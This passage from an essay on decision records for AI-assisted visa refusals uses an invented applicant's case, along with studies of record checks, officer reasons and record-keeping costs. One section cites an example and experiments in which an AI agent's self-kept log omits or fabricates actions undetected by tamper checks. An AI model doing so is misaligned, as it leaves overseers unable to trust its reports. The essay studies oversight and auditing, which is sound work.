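| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
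| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| Can somebody repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive |
| Where and on what grounds can somebody challenge it? | Challenge |

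Refusal letters usually state the outcome and the rule. They are less likely to state what the refusal does not establish and what it depends on, and both would help Quispe. Her refusal does not establish that her employer's letter is a forgery, and saying so might stop the next officer from assuming that it does. If the officer who refused her relied on the warning, the refusal depends on a link between the wholesaler and the forged letters. If the department later traces those letters to another firm, it could use a record of that link to find which refusals to reopen.

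Asking why the matter was unsettled also limits the paperwork. If an applicant hasn't paid a compulsory fee, nobody has to make a judgement, and Brandes would accept an ordinary event log.

### A false record can pass every check

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. A record has conformance if the required fields are filled in and software can detect no contradictions. It has adequacy if the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. It has fidelity if its account of the decision is true. The fourth property, the merits, is whether the decision itself was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong, and someone can then use the record to find the mistake.

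To see what software can check, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 defective variants, each with a single fault.

| Fault | Variants | Rejected by the basic template check | Rejected by all four checks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field needed for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
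| Two parts of the record don't fit together | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Brandes designed both the faults and the checks, so the perfect score in the last column is weak evidence of how well the checks would work in a real office. The zeros are more useful. The basic check tests whether the record has the required sections, and it accepted a record in which all 19 answers were blank.

He then falsified a record about a disputed label. In the true version, the people labelling the item had split two to one. He changed the vote to unanimous and deleted the remaining doubt. The false record passed all four checks, and Brandes judged that it would also satisfy a reader. A reader could detect the change only by checking another record, such as the labelling platform's own log of the votes.

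In another variant, the record accurately described a bad decision. A rule for changes made after a clinical trial had begun was applied to a change made before it began. The checks missed this error too, but a reader could find it by applying the rule to the listed dates, and would know where to send an objection.

Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* why a second record is necessary. In an invented example, a company's AI agent keeps a signed log showing three outgoing emails with attachments, while the mail server shows four. The log's signature is still valid because it authenticates only the entries that are there, so it can't reveal a missing one. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a tamper check on a log that an agent's software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught them all.

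An officer's note that "I read the employer's letter" has the same weakness. The document server can supply the second record, preferably controlled by a team that doesn't answer to the visa office, though that team would still belong to the department that Quispe is suing. An outside body could hold a digital fingerprint of each day's log so that any later edit would be detectable, but the fingerprint wouldn't reveal an event that the server had never logged.

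### Eight entries for the officer's file

For each tool that acts on a case, the file should state:

- the tool and its version
- the stage at which it acted, and whether the officer was in, on or out of the loop there
- the output the officer saw, and any output or basis for it that the system withheld
- whether the officer saw the output before forming a view
- the source documents the officer opened
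- whether the officer had the power to depart from the output
- whether the officer agreed with it or departed from it, and why
- the time of each step

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive records, which software makes automatically, from active ones, which a person has to enter. Most of the items on this list can be recorded passively. Software can log its own version, what it displayed, and which files somebody opened and when. Only the officer can say whether they already had a view and why they agreed. The power to depart needs both kinds of record, because the system's settings show whether the "clear warning" button worked, but not whether a supervisor had told staff never to press it.

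The officer should give a reason for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines. The state added a risk-based recommendation by widening the guideline range, so a judge could follow or ignore the recommendation for a low-risk defendant and still be within the range, with no need to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends reasons for both agreement and disagreement, and an independent judgment before the recommendation appears.

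*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people working with AI agents, offers a good model for recording departures from the automated output. Its record of an override keeps the original output, the changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason, the relevant policy and the time. An optional marker shows whether the reviewer reworded the same decision to improve it or substituted a different one. Without that marker, an officer who fixes the grammar of a refusal and one who turns it into an approval may both appear to have "edited the draft".

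### Rosa Quispe's file, completed

Suppose that Quispe's officer stopped at the warning and was honest about it. The entries for that warning might look like this.

| Entry | Who supplies it | Quispe's file | What it helps a court test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Software | Risk tool 3.2, rule 17: employer's address matches forged letters | Relevant considerations; bias, together with other files |
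| Stage | Software | Before the eligibility assessment; warning stays unless the officer removes it (on the loop) | Authority: which steps the officer controlled |
| Output shown or withheld | Software | Shown: "check employment". Withheld: the forged letters and the name of the firm that supplied them | Fairness; relevant considerations |
| Seen before forming a view | Officer | Yes, no provisional view entered | Fettering; a closed mind |
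| Documents opened | Software | Bank statements. Not opened: employer's letter, house deed | Evidence and the duty to inquire |
| Power to depart | Software and officer | Could clear the warning without approval | Fettering |
| Agreement or departure, with reason | Officer | Agreed: "Employment doubtful because of warning" | Delegation, fettering, fairness |
| Time | Software | Warning displayed 10:42, reason entered 10:50, refusal signed 10:51 | Whether the reason existed at the time of the decision |

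Quispe's lawyer would now have good arguments. The officer relied on a warning Quispe never had a chance to answer, didn't open the letter that answered it, and treated the warning as final on a question the officer had the power to consider.

The file of the officer who weighed her documents would instead list the employer's letter and the deed among the documents opened, and the last reason might read "Set the warning aside. Letter looks genuine, eleven years in post, but no earlier travel and her daughter lives in Halifax." A judge would probably uphold that refusal.

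The other tools need entries too. The file would record that the officer was out of the loop for the sorting and couldn't see the rule, and that the officer kept the stock paragraph unchanged. The tick beside "funds" needs an entry even though it favoured the applicant, because another applicant's tick might be missing by mistake.

### What disappears when an entry does

If the department deleted the output shown to the officer, Quispe would lose most of her case. She would not know about the warning, so she could not allege that it was unfair. The remaining entries would also make little sense, because a reader who saw "agreed" could not tell what the officer had agreed with.

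Without the list of opened documents, the court could still read the officer's honest reason. But if the officer had instead written "I read the employer's letter and found it vague", only the list would show that the officer never opened the letter. Without it, the court would probably accept this specific, plausible but false explanation.

If the record doesn't show whether the officer had the power to depart from the warning, "agreed" could mean that the officer chose to agree or that the screen offered no other option. The reason for agreeing shows whether the officer considered the warning and found it persuasive or just obeyed it. Without that reason, the unopened letter would still suggest that the officer hadn't checked, but the court couldn't tell what the officer had thought of the warning.

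Deleting the tool's version from the record would do little harm to Quispe's claim. But it would hurt the wholesaler's other employees and the staff of the dozen firms next door, because nobody could find every file on which rule 17 had acted. It would also prevent a comparison of how the rule treated different nationalities. Without the recorded times, a court couldn't tell whether the officer wrote the reason before signing or after Quispe sued. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, though it wouldn't catch a false timestamp.

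If the record that should settle a claim is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable rather than treat the gap as proof of wrongdoing, because something may have happened without being recorded. An auditor can report that a claim is undecidable, but a judge has to rule for one side. Since the applicant usually has to prove her case, a missing record tends to help the department that failed to keep it.

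No entry in the record would show what the officer understood. Zhao makes this point about human approvals in general, and it applies even to careful officers.

### Would officers just tick the boxes?

Many required fields end up with nothing useful in them. One of the 25 statements from online platforms that Brandes examined had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts relied on. The example records supplied with his own format were template text, with the same instructions for challenging a decision in five unrelated fields. A department that requires a reason for every warning will soon receive thousands that read "Warning noted and considered".

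Experimental evidence suggests that such a requirement can still help. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a draft, four of them deliberately flawed. (This Tao is an education researcher, not the Canadian lawyer.) Sixty-four students had to write a short reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, and 65 only had to choose. The students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and the others accepted 65%. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often (86% and 81%, respectively).

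The reasons students gave were often poor. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion most commonly wrote something like "worth adding", and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for every flawed suggestion. Ten of the 64 students accepted all eight flawed suggestions.

So requiring written reasons may improve a decision even when the reasons are nearly useless to later readers. A visa office shouldn't rely on an effect of that size, because students revising their own work in class have more time and more interest in the result than an officer with a full queue. The experiment also didn't test whether the effect lasts over hundreds of files.

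Narrower questions would help. "Which document answers the warning?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Did you consider the warning?", and a reviewer can check the answer against the log. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at correction rates, reasons and review times together with a close reading of individual cases, since a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. A manager could also search for identical reasons across many files, which is how Brandes found the template text in his own examples.

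### Altered records and watched staff

Some people will evade record-keeping or manipulate the information, which is worse than filling a field with a stock phrase. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues "performing mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit.

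That is one person's account. Chappidi and colleagues also list falsification among the things employees might do, but they did not count how often it happened. They recruited people with software experience through an online platform, and few worked in anything like a visa office. The survey is still reasonable evidence that record-keeping provokes some evasion, and officials facing a lawsuit are unlikely to be less tempted to tidy up a file. A log that nobody can edit would have exposed the mass changes, because it would have recorded both the changes and their reversal.

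Managers can also use such a log to monitor staff. In the survey, 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who had become depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If a visa office records how long each document stays open, a manager can use the figures to rank officers by speed. Officers would then have a reason to skim, which the log is meant to detect. If the manager rewards long reading times instead, officers can leave a bank statement open without reading it.

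A department could forbid managers to use the log for performance targets and give access only to auditors and courts. This is the best available answer, but it depends on management keeping its word, which officers may reasonably doubt. The department could also record only which documents the officer opened, not every scroll and pause. This smaller log would still show whether the officer opened the letter from Quispe's employer, which her case depends on.

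### What would it cost?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that American administrative law has weakened government by adding procedures without removing any. Each requirement may look sensible alone, but agencies over-document their decisions to survive lawsuits, and the procedures mainly benefit organisations that can afford to use them. This is a serious objection to requiring another form, especially for people waiting for a visa, who would prefer a faster decision to a more detailed record.

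Most of the staff time would go to the officer's part. In the student experiment, excluding those who accepted everything, the median time for eight decisions was about 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per decision. An office handling 100,000 files a year, with one such reason in each, would spend about 610 hours writing them, or roughly four months of one officer's time. If each reason took two minutes, the total would be about 3,300 hours, close to two full-time officers.

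Two minutes is also a lot for a nine-minute file like Quispe's. If IRCC's figures for Chinook apply to such files, those two minutes would cancel most or all of the time the tool saves. A department that adopted automation to clear a backlog would not welcome this. But if the tool saves time only when nobody records what the officer did with its output, the department has overstated the saving.

Automatic entries take no time from officers, but they do need storage. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can require vast amounts. Eight short entries per tool need little storage by comparison, and a file can cite the version of a rule without including a copy.

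### Exposing an officer's unfinished thoughts

Officers need to be able to change their minds. If every early doubt could end up in court, they may stop writing doubts down, or pretend to have had none. The Federal Court pointed out in *Mehrara* that review for reasonableness has never extended to reasons a decision-maker considered but did not rely on.

Most of the eight entries record events rather than thoughts. The system displaying a warning at 10:42 is an event, much like the arrival of a fax, and so is the officer never opening a letter. The officer's reason for agreeing is part of the final decision, and being unable to put it in writing is a more serious problem than having it exposed.

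The objection is much stronger against recording a provisional view. If the officer enters "approve", sees the warning and changes to "refuse", Quispe's lawyer will present the change as proof that the machine made the decision. It might equally show that the officer learned something relevant and responded sensibly. A department could collect provisional views only in a random sample of files and use them to study the tool. In other files, it would record whether the officer had formed a view before the output appeared, but not what that view was. Entries would be more honest, but the department would lose the best evidence of whether the warning changed a particular result.

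### Gaming the warnings

If applicants learn which patterns trigger a warning, some will avoid them. For example, a forger who finds out about rule 17 will put a different address on the next letter. British tribunals have accepted this argument about the Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages. The charity Public Law Project took its request for the secret criteria to a tribunal and lost. According to a summary by Casemine, the tribunal feared a "mosaic effect", in which people piece together the criteria from separate disclosures. In the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), Judge Citron rejected the charity's arguments that the first ruling was irrational, lacked evidence or gave inadequate reasons.

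But that dispute was about publication. The charity told Local Government Lawyer that the first tribunal had recognised the potential for bias and noted that judicial review was available to challenge the tool's apparent discriminatory effect. Judicial review would be of little use if the department kept no record for the court to see. A judge can read the criteria in private, so secrecy justifies restricting access to the record but not deleting it.

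Quispe's position is harder, because she can't answer a concern that nobody tells her about. The officer could write to her that the department has doubts about letters from her employer's address and ask for proof that she works there. She would then know enough to reply, but a forger could also learn something from such a request, and a hundred of them might reveal the rule. The department should usually accept that loss of secrecy in a visa case, because an honest applicant's trip is at stake and a forger can defeat the rule by changing an address. The case for withholding details may be stronger when the warning comes from an active criminal investigation.

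### Privacy

A fuller record also holds more about people other than the applicant. The evidence behind "check employment" includes three earlier applicants' letters, and a log of an asylum case could reveal what somebody told an interviewer about torture. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may harm people if they leak and may interest the police or intelligence agencies. Only 18% of respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey agreed that reuse of the data was a concern for their record-keeping, which suggests many organisations haven't thought much about it.

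The file can reduce the risk by pointing to documents instead of copying them. An entry such as "Employer's letter, not opened" reveals almost nothing by itself. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields needed to settle the question, and would also limit access and retention. For visa refusals, the retention period should last at least until the time for a challenge has passed and any court case has ended.

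Deleting data to protect privacy can make it harder to assess whether a system is fair. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of a British police force that used face recognition on crowds and deleted the images of people the system did not recognise. A department that deletes the nationality field from its logs would also find it harder to check whether its warnings fall mainly on Peruvians.

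### Full records for some files only

A department might keep full records only for refusals, since people it approves rarely sue. Software would still have to start the log when the officer opens the file, because nobody knows yet how the case will end. The software could then discard most of the log if the officer approves.

Keeping records only for refusals would save space but distort the picture of how officers work. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 files, and officers clear the warning and approve 600 of the applicants. They refuse the other 400, agreeing with the warning in 380 of those cases. A department with records only for refusals would find that its officers had agreed with the tool 95% of the time, when the true rate across all 1,000 files is 38%. The department could not defend its officers against a charge of rubber-stamping, or compare successful applicants with similar ones who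 were refused.

It would also miss people who suffer without a refusal, such as the Haitian applicants whose files waited longer in Canada's spousal programme.

Keeping full records only for flagged files leaves a different gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If a tool failed to flag a forged letter, or sent an honest applicant for closer scrutiny without attaching a warning, the department would have no full record of the mistake. It would also have no full records of unflagged files to compare with Quispe's, so it couldn't estimate how much difference the warning made.

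A better compromise is to divide the entries between the software and the officers. The software would keep its short log for every file until the time for a challenge had passed. Officers would write reasons for all refusals, for any adverse output they relied on, and for a random sample of the remaining files. In an office with 100,000 files and 30,000 refusals, a sample of 2,000 approvals would mean about 32,000 written reasons, or somewhat more if officers relied on adverse outputs in other approvals. The software should choose the sample after the officer has selected an outcome and before the officer moves on, so that officers can't take more care over files they know will be read.
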